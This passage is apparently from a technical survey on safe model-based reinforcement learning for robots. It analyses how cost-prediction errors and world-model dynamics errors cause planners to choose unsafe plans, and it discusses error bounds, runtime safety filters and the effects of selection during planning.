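The other remedy is to change the filter's threshold and keep the model as it is. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out violations, to limit missed spills to 12%. This gave a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch sensing and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only filter had to stop the arm whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%.

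This kept spills near the target but made the colour-only robot far less useful. It poured an empty bottle, which is always safe, in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch sensing. A filter that could not tell full bottles from empty ones would reach about 12% at the same miss rate. The comparison is rough, because the calibration applies to chunks of actions and a pour takes several chunks, but it suggests the colour images helped very little.

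Even with touch, the robot refused to pour 40% of the time. Its world model also kept the touch reading fixed during each imagined rollout. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable for pouring, where touch readings change slowly. In tasks such as inserting a part, contact changes quickly, so the model would have to predict touch as well. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) trains a world model that predicts both camera images and touch readings. This model predicted some aspects of touch slightly better than a touch-only model, but its touch predictions were accurate only over short horizons.

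## How do cost error and dynamics error each make an imagined plan unsafe?

The planner can miss a violation because of a cost error, where the model correctly predicts that the robot will reach an unsafe state but the cost head gives that state a low cost. It can also miss one because of a dynamics error, where the model predicts that the robot will stay outside a hazard it actually enters. In that case, the plan leads to a violation even if the cost head scores the predicted state correctly. A planner with exact predictions can still choose an unsafe plan if it looks only a few steps ahead.

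### Splitting the error in a fixed plan

Take one sequence of actions and run it twice, once in the world model and once in the real environment. Let $\hat s_k$ be the imagined state at step $k$ and $s_k$ the true state. Let $c$ be the true cost of a state and $C$ the cost head's prediction. The predicted cost minus the true cost is then

$$C(\hat s_k) - c(s_k) = \underbrace{C(\hat s_k) - c(\hat s_k)}_{\text{head's part}} + \underbrace{c(\hat s_k) - c(s_k)}_{\text{dynamics part}}.$$

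The head's part is the cost-prediction error on the imagined state. The dynamics part is the difference between the correct cost of the imagined state and the cost of the true state. This difference is zero when the model predicts the state correctly or makes an error that does not affect the cost.

Suppose a hazard has a radius of 20 cm and the real robot is inside it, so the true cost is 1.

| Case | True distance from centre | Imagined distance | Head's prediction | Head's part | Dynamics part | Total error |
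|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, scored safe | 15 cm | 15 cm | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong place, scored correctly | 19 cm | 21 cm | 0.01 | +0.01 | −1 | −0.99 |
| Wrong place, false alarm | 19 cm | 21 cm | 0.90 | +0.90 | −1 | −0.10 |

In the top two cases, the planner receives a predicted cost near zero for a step that is a violation, but the remedies differ. When the model predicts the robot's position correctly, a better cost head fixes the error and better dynamics would not help. When the model places the robot 21 cm from the hazard's centre, even the exact cost rule gives 0, because that position is outside the hazard. In the bottom row, the two errors nearly cancel, so improving only the cost head would make the prediction worse.

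The harm from a dynamics error depends on where the plan goes. A straight path through the centre of this hazard is inside it for 40 cm, and a sideways error of 2 cm shortens that to 39.8 cm. A path that passes 19 cm from the centre is inside for 12.5 cm, and the same 2 cm error can make the imagined path miss the hazard entirely. The average dynamics error over all states is therefore a poor measure of safety, because small errors matter mostly near the edges of hazards.

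The division of blame also depends on which state the head is tested on. The formula above uses the imagined state. An equally valid version tests the head on the true state and counts the rest as the effect of the dynamics:

$$C(\hat s_k) - c(s_k) = \big[C(s_k) - c(s_k)\big] + \big[C(\hat s_k) - C(s_k)\big].$$

Suppose the head has never learned this hazard and outputs 0 everywhere, while the real robot is at 19 cm and the imagined one is at 21 cm. The original formula assigns the whole error to the dynamics, since the head is right about the imagined state, while the alternative assigns it all to the head. Both versions are correct, because fixing either component alone would leave the violation hidden. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses both versions in different proofs.

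### A bound with a separate term for each error

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a limit on how far the return predicted by a learned model can be from the true return, which is the discounted total of all future rewards. Their lemma extends a 2018 bound by Asadi, Misra and Littman, who assumed that the agent knows the true reward. It concerns rewards, but a cost is also one number per step, so it carries over to any cost that meets its assumptions. For a policy $\pi$, the difference between the two returns is at most

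$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{g\,L_r}{1-g\,L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\Big), \quad \text{where } g = \gamma\,(1+L_\pi).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the reward model's largest error on any state and action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. For each function, if two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times $d$, where $L$ is that function's constant. The lemma also requires $g\,L_f$ to be below 1.

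The formula follows from four steps:

1. The reward model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ at every step. The discounted sum of these errors is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The imagined and true states start out equal. Each step multiplies the distance between them by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ and adds at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$.
3. A distance of $e$ between the states changes the true reward by at most $L_r(1+L_\pi)e$.
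4. The discounted sum of these changes gives the dynamics term.

A fixed plan does not react to the state, so its $L_\pi$ is 0. The table shows some cases where $L_f = L_r = 1$, both errors are 0.01, and a cost between 0 and 1 replaces the reward.

| Discount $\gamma$ | $L_\pi$ | Cost term | Dynamics term | Bound | Largest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10 |
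| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

In the top row, the dynamics error can do nine times as much damage as the cost error. In the other rows, the bound is as large as the largest possible total cost, so it rules nothing out. If $L_\pi$ rises to 0.12 at a discount of 0.9, the lemma's condition fails, and Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

The bound held on all 525 small test problems used to check it. Of these, 150 used smooth artificial functions for the dynamics and reward, and 375 came from a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. At the median, the bound was about 65 times larger than the actual difference in return (29 times on the control problems and 286 times on the artificial ones). In the tightest cases it was almost exact, so no smaller formula of the same form could hold in general.

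Timor and colleagues present the lemma as a way to attribute the error in the return, and they use its two coefficients to divide a data budget between dynamics and rewards. But the coefficients only bound how much each error could affect the return. The bound is so loose that a larger dynamics term is weak evidence that dynamics error caused a particular failure.

### Why a 0-or-1 cost breaks the smoothness assumption

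The lemma needs a finite $L_r$, but a 0-or-1 cost does not have one. Two positions 2 cm apart on opposite sides of a hazard's edge differ in cost by 1, a rate of 50 per metre. At 2 mm apart the rate is 500 per metre, and it grows without limit as the positions get closer.

Smoothing the cost still leaves the dynamics term too large to be useful. If the cost rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 2 cm, $L_r$ would be 50, with distances in metres. The dynamics term in the top row of the table would then rise from 0.9 to 45, while the total cost cannot exceed 10.

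Song and Cai also derive a version of the bound that assumes the learned reward model is smooth, rather than the true reward. Neural networks usually satisfy this, but a 0-or-1 cost then makes the model-error term large. A continuous head that outputs a low score outside the hazard and a high score inside must output 0.5 somewhere near the edge, where the true cost is either 0 or 1, so its largest error is at least 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.5 alone adds 5 to the bound.

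For a 0-or-1 cost, it works better to count the steps on which the imagined and true states are on opposite sides of the boundary. The dynamics part of the error is 1 or −1 on those steps and 0 on all others, so its sum over a plan cannot exceed their number. The states can be on opposite sides only when the true state's distance from the boundary is smaller than the state error, which is why the path that grazes the hazard is much more sensitive than the path through its centre.

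The lemma can still apply to a margin like the ones that Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' heads predict, because the distance to a hazard's edge changes by at most 1 cm when the robot moves 1 cm. A bound on the margin's error also supports a safety rule. If the predicted margin exceeds that bound, the true state is safe.

### How each error grows with the length of the plan

Song and Cai mainly study world models whose states are graphs, such as networks of software agents and the tools they call, but they also analyse ordinary latent world models. Suppose each imagined step adds at most $\varepsilon_F$ to the state error, the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the learned reward changes by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance. Over a plan of $H$ steps without discounting, the error in the predicted total is then at most

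$$L_R\,\varepsilon_F\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} + \varepsilon_R H.$$

The reward error grows in proportion to the length of the plan because each step adds a new error. The dynamics error grows faster because errors in the predicted state accumulate from step to step. After $k$ steps the state error can be as large as $k\varepsilon_F$, and summing this bound over steps $k = 0$ to $H-1$ gives the factor $H(H-1)/2$.

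This formula assumes that the rollout starts from the correct state and that the learned dynamics neither stretch nor shrink an existing error. This is the case $L_F = 1$, where $L_F$ is the most that one step can multiply the error. The table uses the general version, which Song and Cai prove, to give the factor that multiplies $L_R\varepsilon_F$, with the factor that multiplies $\varepsilon_R$ for comparison.

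| Term | 15 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, each step shrinks errors to 80% ($L_F = 0.8$) | 51 | 125 |
| Dynamics, errors neither grow nor shrink ($L_F = 1$) | 105 | 435 |
| Dynamics, each step enlarges errors by 20% ($L_F = 1.2$) | 285 | 5,759 |
| Reward model | 15 | 30 |

Doubling the plan's length doubles the reward term and multiplies the dynamics term by about 2.5 in the stable system, 4 in the neutral one and 20 in the unstable one. A robot braking to a halt is closer to the stable case because small differences in its speed die away, while a pole starting to fall is closer to the unstable one.

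These are upper limits, and real errors need not follow them. On simulated graphs with fixed connections, a message-passing network had a median squared error of 0.0018 after one step and 0.0002 after 32. Error did not accumulate over longer rollouts because disturbances died away in that setting. A simpler graph network, tested on one type of graph, reached a median error of several billion after 32 steps. Here the choice of network mattered more than the length of the rollout.

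With a 0-or-1 cost, the quadratic growth must also stop at some point, because the dynamics part of the error cannot exceed 1 on any step, or $H$ over a plan of $H$ steps. The growth is quadratic early in the plan, while the imagined robot is still close to the real one. After that, the predicted cost can be wrong on every step.

### States that exist only in the model

Splitting the error into a head's part and a dynamics part assumes that the imagined state has a true cost, $c(\hat s_k)$. That makes sense if the state corresponds to some real arrangement of robot and hazard, but a flawed dynamics model can also produce states that match no real situation and so have no definite true cost.

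*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows the problem for rewards in Shooter, a simple video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 points for a hit, or 20 if the bullet strikes the bullseye. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion indicates the reward.

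Talvitie's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a 7-by-5-pixel patch around the same position in the current image. For some pixels of an explosion, the patch is too small to include the bullet that causes it. The model therefore predicts a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game.

For planning, the best reward for this image is 20, because the imagined bullet hit a bullseye. A reward function cannot learn this value from recorded data, because the image never occurs there. The exact rules of the game do not determine this value either, because a reward function can assign any value to the misshapen explosion and still be right about every image that the game can produce.

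The usual error bound ignores this possibility. It adds the reward model's error on real states to a term for the dynamics, and the dynamics term treats every wrong state as if the reward there were as wrong as it could be. Talvitie instead runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions and compares the rewards step by step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t, a_t) - \hat R(\hat s_t, a_t)\big|\Big],$$

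where $R$ is the true reward in the real state $s_t$ and $\hat R$ is the predicted reward in the model's state $\hat s_t$. Talvitie's name for this sum is the hallucinated reward error. It limits the error in the predicted value of a rollout, and it is never larger than the two-term bound. The proof requires a deterministic environment and actions that do not depend on the current state, a condition that a fixed plan meets.

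This sum has no separate dynamics term. If the model generates a misshapen explosion but the reward model still gives it the correct 20 points, the error on that step is zero. For costs, the same sum adds the sizes of the total errors in the last column of the hazard table. The total error is always well defined, even when there is no well-defined way to divide it between the head and the dynamics.

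Talvitie then tested planners in three versions of Shooter. For each action, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps in the learned model, then chose the action with the highest average reward. DAgger-MC trained the dynamics model to predict the next image from real images. Hallucinated DAgger-MC also trained it to recover the correct image from its own earlier predictions. Talvitie combined each method with three reward functions: an exact rule that checks for explosions at the three target positions, a reward model trained on real images, and a reward model trained to map the dynamics model's own images to the actual rewards.

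- With 7-by-7 patches, which are large enough for exact predictions, DAgger-MC did about as well as planning with a perfect model. Hallucinated DAgger-MC did slightly worse with the exact rule, and training the reward model on imagined images closed the gap.
- When the bullseyes moved from side to side, the dynamics model could not predict them, because one image does not show which way a bullseye is moving. DAgger-MC failed badly with the exact rule. It beat random play only when its reward model had trained on imagined images. Hallucinated DAgger-MC did much better.
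- With 7-by-5 patches, both methods failed with the exact rule. Hallucinated DAgger-MC with a reward model trained on imagined images did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

In the two versions with flawed dynamics, even the reward model trained only on real images beat the exact rule. Talvitie treats this as luck, because that reward model had no training on images that only the dynamics model produces.

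The experiment measured rewards in a small game. Training a cost head on imagined states would be harder when costs are rare, because it still takes real violations: each imagined state must be paired with the cost that followed in reality. Talvitie also warns that when rewards are sparse, predicting a sequence of them may be much harder than predicting states.

The result means that the cost head can be wrong even when it follows the exact cost rule. Suppose that whenever the model places the robot 21 cm from a hazard's centre, the real robot is inside the hazard 30% of the time. The best output for that imagined state is then 0.3, although the exact rule gives 0. A head that outputs 0.01 is therefore wrong, as well as the dynamics.

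Definitions of hallucination that consider only the dynamics classify these errors differently. *MEND* (2026), a method for finding and correcting errors in world models, defines a rollout as free of hallucination if its states match the environment's true transitions. Under this definition, a rollout that puts the robot in the right place but wrongly scores it as safe is free of hallucination, while one that gets the shape of an explosion wrong is not, even if its predicted reward is correct.

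### When the imagined robot escapes from the hazard

Training data without violations can cause errors in the dynamics as well as the cost head. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on camera images of a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the data did not include the car entering the rectangle. When the model imagined actions that drove the car into the rectangle, the next image showed the car in a different, safe place.

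Dynamics error is the main problem here. When the world model imagines an impossible escape, the classifier is right to score the final imagined state as safe, so better labels for the classifier would not help. The safety filter's value function learns entirely from imagined rollouts, so it treats the impossible escape as a real one. Seo and colleagues report that such optimism can make a filter miss failures that are absent from the training data, and even some that appear in it.

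The escape is also hard to detect from the predicted state, because that state resembles many ordinary safe states. Seo and colleagues therefore evaluate the transition instead. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action, and treat strong disagreement among the networks as a failure to avoid.

Other errors in a world model can hide a violation too. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of failure. They did not measure costs, but each kind has a clear consequence for an imagined plan:

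- Perceptual failure: the model's picture of the present is already wrong before it predicts anything. Given a new maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then steer around walls that are not there and into ones that are.
- Ignored actions: the predicted future hardly changes when the actions change. Every plan then gets nearly the same predicted cost, so the planner cannot tell a safe one from an unsafe one. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between examples and checking whether the prediction error rises.
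- Scene divergence: a long rollout produces an impossible event, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong. The escaping car is a failure of this kind.

Hansen and Wang found these failures mostly in situations that were rare in the training data, especially at the edges of what the agents had visited. They also built three warning signals that need no labels. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value. They concluded that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, which may also be a common cause of cost error and dynamics error. A policy that rarely enters hazards produces few examples of unsafe states and of how the robot moves into and out of them.

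They measured quality by the accuracy of predicted images, which can miss the errors that matter for safety. A 2 cm error in the robot's imagined position changes very few pixels, but it can make a violation disappear from the imagined plan.

### Dynamics errors leave a trace that cost errors do not

Training data that covers the original environment well does not help if the environment changes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. A plan that covers 50 cm in the model covers 75 cm in the zone, so the car reaches an obstacle that the model predicted it would not reach.

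Three existing safety filters let the car collide. One had no way to adapt to model error. Another, from Seo and colleagues, used an ensemble trained on the same data as the world model. Its members made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision. The third adjusts its threshold by comparing its value function with that function's training target. Both came from the same faulty model, so they were consistent with each other, and the warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

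After every action, Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. Recent mismatches set a radius around the next predicted state. The filter searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value and steps in if that value is too low. In the slippery zone, the mismatch rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

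They repeated the comparison with a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With no deliberate change to the environment, their filter had the fewest failures and completed the task about as often as the others. When they delayed the images or changed the duration of each predicted step, the filter of Seo and colleagues failed least often, but it frequently stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

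They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received old images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best earlier filter.

Cao and Bansal's method detects dynamics errors at run time without cost labels, by comparing the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next image. This comparison can't detect cost-prediction errors. If the robot is where the model predicted but the cost head scores a hazard as safe, the mismatch is small and the safety filter becomes less restrictive. The same happens if the encoder leaves the hazard out of both latent states. Only a recorded violation can expose these errors.

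This difference offers a rough way to sort violations by cause after they happen. A large mismatch on the steps before a violation suggests a dynamics error, while a small one suggests that the cost head or encoder was wrong, or that the observations did not show the hazard. This can misclassify violations, because a large mismatch may have nothing to do with the hazard, and a very small position error can be enough to cross the hazard's edge.

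### When exact predictions are still not enough

A plan can be unsafe even when cost error and dynamics error are both zero, because the violation may lie beyond the planner's horizon. Suppose a fast-moving robot needs 20 steps to stop but plans only 15 steps ahead. By the time a collision appears in its plan, the robot can no longer avoid it, even though every earlier prediction of zero cost was correct. Moving obstacles cause the same problem if they can block the robot's escape before the danger appears in the plan.

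Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with a planner that used the constrained cross-entropy method and a perfect simulator instead of a learned model. This planner still had trouble staying safe in tasks with more obstacles or moving ones, such as one where the Point robot has to reach buttons. They attribute the violations to its short horizon and its lack of a cost critic, a network that estimates costs beyond the end of the plan.

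That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding a critic to the simulator-based planner. One of SafeDreamer's planners also judges a plan's safety only by the costs within its horizon, so the missing critic may not be the whole cause. The search may also have failed to find an existing safe plan. Still, the comparison shows that a perfect model is not enough to make this kind of planner safe.

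A longer horizon covers more of the future but also gives a learned model more steps where it can make errors. In the neutral case of Song and Cai's bound, going from 15 to 30 steps doubles the reward model's term and quadruples the dynamics term. A cost critic avoids the longer rollout, but it learns from the cost head's predictions and can pass on their errors. On the harder level of the Goal task, the version of SafeDreamer that plans with a cost critic was more cautious than the version without one.

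### An experiment that could assign the blame

A direct test would run the same planner with every combination of true or learned dynamics and true or learned costs, using the same starting states and horizon, and count real violations.

| | True cost | Learned cost head |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | Only the horizon and the search can cause violations | Adds the cost head's errors |
| Learned dynamics | Adds dynamics errors | Adds both |

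A simulator can supply most of what is needed to test the two errors separately. To test the learned cost head with true dynamics, the tester runs each candidate plan in the simulator, renders the images, encodes them and scores the resulting latent states with the head. Testing the learned dynamics with the true cost is harder, because the cost rule needs the positions of the robot and the hazards, and the model predicts only a latent vector. The tester has to train a separate network to read positions from the latent state, and that network's errors affect the result. If a predicted latent state matches no real state, the positions may be meaningless.

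Suppose the planner commits 2 violations per episode with the true cost and dynamics, 10 with only the cost head learned, 8 with only the dynamics learned and 11 with both learned. Learning the cost adds 8 violations when the dynamics are true but only 3 when they are learned. The effects overlap because an error in either part is enough to hide some violations from the planner. Averaging the two increases attributes 5.5 of the 9 extra violations to the cost head, and the same calculation attributes 3.5 to the dynamics. The remaining 2 violations come from the horizon and the search.

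None of the studies above tested all four combinations on a cost signal. Talvitie's experiment comes closest. It combined adequate and flawed dynamics with exact and learned rewards. In that experiment, an exact reward rule could fail badly when the dynamics were wrong. Huang and colleagues' simulator-based planner corresponds to the case where both the dynamics and the cost are true.

In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, the model with infrared images missed almost no violations on the current step but missed a fifth of them in imagined rollouts, so nearly all of those misses came from prediction. The model may have predicted wax that was too cool, or the classifier may have misjudged imagined states. The results do not separate these causes.

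Nath and colleagues' robot arm became far less safe when they removed only the margin for dynamics error and kept the learned constraint. Dynamics errors clearly mattered in that task, but there was no run with the true constraint, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the learned one.

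## Why does planning make the cost head's mistakes matter more?

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the best score, so the plan it chooses isn't typical. An unsafe plan can get the best score because the cost head has missed the danger. Error bounds for a fixed plan don't account for this selection.

### One missed plan is enough

Suppose the planner samples 500 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. The unsafe plans cut through a hazard, so they reach the goal sooner and earn more reward than any safe plan. The cost head accepts all 400 safe plans and misses 5% of the unsafe ones, so 5 unsafe plans pass on average. If the head's errors on different plans are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

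$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The planner then ranks the accepted plans by predicted reward, which puts the unsafe plan first. A robot that picked an accepted plan at random would choose an unsafe one only about 1.2% of the time.

| Share of unsafe plans that the head misses | Random accepted plan is unsafe | Highest-reward accepted plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 63% |
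| 0.1% | 0.025% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0025% | 1.0% |

To keep the risk of a bad choice at 1%, the cost head could miss at most one unsafe plan in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take a test on about 30,000 independent unsafe plans with no misses, by the rule of three.

The example depends on unsafe plans earning more reward than safe ones. If the safe route were also the fastest, the planner would rank it above any unsafe plan the cost head missed, and the mistake would do no harm. In the Goal task, the straight line to the goal often runs through a hazard, so reaching the goal quickly conflicts with avoiding hazards.

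### Errors that several plans share

Real errors are rarely independent, because similar plans lead to similar latent states, which get similar scores. Suppose the 100 unsafe plans follow 10 routes, and the head either passes or rejects all the plans along a route. The chance that at least one plan passes falls to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If the head either passes or rejects all 100 plans, the chance is only 5%, but when one passes, they all do.

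When the cost head's errors are correlated, the planner is less likely to make a bad choice at any one moment, but a bad choice is harder to correct. Although the planner replans after every action, a head that misses a whole hazard now will probably miss it from the next position too.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, analyse selection in planners that look for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. Their cost is a distance to the goal, not a safety cost. They treat the predicted cost of each plan as its true cost plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and Gaussian and the plans differ little in reality, the chosen plan looks better than it is by up to about

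$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $N$ is the number of plans. This is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy estimates to be too good. The formula gives 3.5$\sigma$ for 500 plans and 4.3$\sigma$ for 9,000, so reducing the error usually helps more than reducing the number of plans.

The planner in this analysis only looks for the lowest cost, so an error that all plans share doesn't affect its choice. But if a planner compares each cost with a fixed budget, a shared error can make it accept or reject every plan.

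### What repeated sampling adds

The constrained cross-entropy method refits its distribution to the best plans and samples again, which can lead the search towards the head's mistakes. Suppose the head misses only plans that cross one corner of the hazard, and 5 of the 500 plans in the first round cross it. If the planner keeps the 50 best accepted plans, it keeps these 5 and the 45 best safe ones. If the next round sampled in the same proportions as the kept plans, 50 of its 500 plans would cross the corner and take all 50 places.

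A Gaussian can't reproduce those proportions exactly, so a real planner may move more slowly or settle somewhere in between. But the 5% miss rate holds only for the first round, because the search then moves to where the cost head is wrong.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how the success rate changes as the planner keeps searching, using released latent world models and a cost based on distance to a goal image. One task, Wall, requires moving through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and refitted its sampling distribution to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. The researchers then ran the current plan in the simulator. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the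 problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The effect varied a lot. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. Part of the failure on Wall came from training data whose position labels didn't match the images. SafeDreamer stops after six rounds, which may limit the damage, but nobody in these studies ran the same test on a safety cost.

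On Wall, the predicted cost could not tell failing plans from successful ones. Its AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%.

Tian and colleagues had more success by training a small network to infer the robot's actions from the predicted states. Their planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones, and success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. This check targets errors in the predicted motion. If the model predicts the robot's position correctly but the cost head wrongly scores that position as safe, the actions still match and the planner doesn't penalise the plan.

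A larger search can also help. Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the planner's cost rated that solution better than every plan the planner had tried. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, it did in 17 of 20 failures, so in those cases the planner had missed a good plan. On a set of robot-arm tasks, it never did. There, the cost distinguished success from failure well on real outcomes (AUROC 0.94) but no better than chance on predicted ones. Searching four times as many plans lowered the true cost only in settings where the planner had missed a good plan.

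A stronger optimiser did not make the robot less safe in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026). Younger trained a world model on recorded data from the Goal task and replaced the cost head with a network that predicts the distance to the nearest violation. An optimiser that refined a small sampled plan step by step had fewer violations than sampling planners that drew 128 times as many plans in the same time, though the difference was not statistically significant. The same optimiser was much less safe without a sampled plan to start from. The predicted distance changes gradually from one state to the next, which may leave fewer isolated errors for the optimiser to exploit than a 0-or-1 cost does.

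### Why a safety margin can fail on the chosen plan

A safety margin, which passes a plan only if its predicted cost is well below the limit, can fail on the plans that a planner selects even if it is correct on average. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for optimisation problems with a learned constraint, such as designing water pipes that keep the pressure high enough, rather than for reinforcement learning. A conformal margin that covered the constraint's error on about 90% of random inputs covered it on as few as 17% of the decisions that the optimiser returned.

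Their proof uses decisions made of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. A decision is safe if $u + v \le 1$, but the learned constraint ignores $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$. Its error is therefore $u$, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error on 90% of random decisions. That margin limits $v$ to 0.1 but doesn't limit $u$. If the objective favours large values of both numbers, the optimiser chooses $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, which is unsafe. Raising the margin to 0.99 lowers $v$ to 0.01, but the decision is still unsafe. If every objective favours large values of both, every decision is unsafe, even when the margin covers the error on nearly all random decisions.

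Thind and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the margin on decisions that the optimiser returns for a sample of objectives. No margin certified this way exceeded its target violation rate on the new objectives they checked. For a robot, the equivalent would be to run the planner from many starting states in a simulator and set the threshold from the plans it chooses.

### When every plan looks unsafe

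Overestimating cost can leave the planner with no plans to choose from. On image tasks, SafeDreamer accepts a plan only if its predicted cost, scaled to 1,000 steps, is below 2, which is a mean of 0.002 per step. The table shows what happens when the head assigns the same small cost to every safe state.

| Predicted cost of a safe state | Scaled cost of a safe plan | Highest cost allowed on one riskier step |
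|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 0.0019 | 1.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 2.0 | None, because every plan fails |

The cost head can easily output costs this small. If 0.2% of training steps are violations, a calibrated head that doesn't yet distinguish safe states from unsafe ones outputs 0.002 everywhere, and every plan fails.

On tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the cost from the reconstructed observation instead of predicting it with the cost head, which let them set the budget to 0.

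When every plan is safe but fails the test, SafeDreamer falls back to ranking plans by lowest predicted cost. That ranking depends on tiny differences in the head's output that are unrelated to danger. It doesn't favor plans that approach the goal, and the robot may never collect the data that would correct the head.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found this kind of over-caution when they tested errors separately in a simple navigation problem. With exact dynamics, errors in the predicted constraint margins made their planner too conservative. With exact margins but a large error in the robot's speed, the planner repeatedly violated the constraints.

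Independent errors on single steps make a planner cautious, unlike the errors in the example of the 500 plans. Suppose a planner rejects a plan if any step looks unsafe, and each step has an independent 5% chance of a wrong score. A safe plan of 15 steps then passes only 46% of the time, and a plan that spends 10 steps inside a hazard almost never passes. The dangerous errors are those that cover a whole crossing of a hazard, such as when the head has never learned that hazard.

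### Errors in a policy trained on imagined costs

Training a policy in imagination also moves it towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, even though the policy doesn't rank 500 plans at each step. Errors in those predictions do lasting harm if they don't average out.

Timor and colleagues examined this for rewards and for REINFORCE, a standard method that estimates how to change a policy from sampled rollouts. They proved that independent, zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the estimated gradient correct on average. The noise only adds variance, which shrinks in proportion to the number of rollouts $K$. Systematic bias behaves differently. If the reward is wrong by a fixed amount $b(s,a)$ that depends on the state and action, the expected squared error of the gradient is

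$$\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var} + \lVert \nabla B \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the estimate from a single rollout and $B$ is the total bias that the policy expects to collect. Going from 100 rollouts to 10,000 divides the variance term by 100 and leaves the bias term unchanged.

The result also applies to costs. A trained cost head is a fixed function, so it gives a latent state the same score every time. Missing a hazard is therefore a bias that more imagined rollouts will not reveal. The proofs assume that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so any errors in the imagined motion are additional.

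If the cost head's bias is the same in every state, every policy accumulates the same amount of it over a fixed-length rollout, so the bias contributes no gradient. The small positive cost predicted on safe states therefore barely changes the direction of the policy's updates. However, it raises the predicted total that the agent compares with its budget, so the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, can rise even if the policy is safe.

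The cost critic spreads the cost head's errors, both missed violations and false costs, to other states. SafeDreamer discounts each future step by 0.997, so if the robot is 100 steps away from a single violation, a correct critic gives its state a cost of about 0.74. If the cost head misses the violation, the critic predicts no cost from it at any of those 100 steps. In a policy that never violates the constraint, a false cost of 0.002 per step adds up to about 0.67, or two thirds of a violation.

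Training also favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues point out that if those actions also earn a high reward, the policy treats them as safe. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the error can then build up because each underestimate becomes part of the training target for other states. With a discount of 0.99, an underestimate of 0.01 in every target can grow to 1, the cost of a whole violation. To counter this, the paper proposes training the policy on an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of the cost.

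Latyshev and colleagues directly observed the effect of selecting low cost estimates in their agent, SPOWL, which trains several cost critics. When they built the training targets from the critics' lowest estimate, the agent underestimated costs and committed dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made it overestimate costs and perform worse, and using the average worked best.

### Updating the penalty from real episodes

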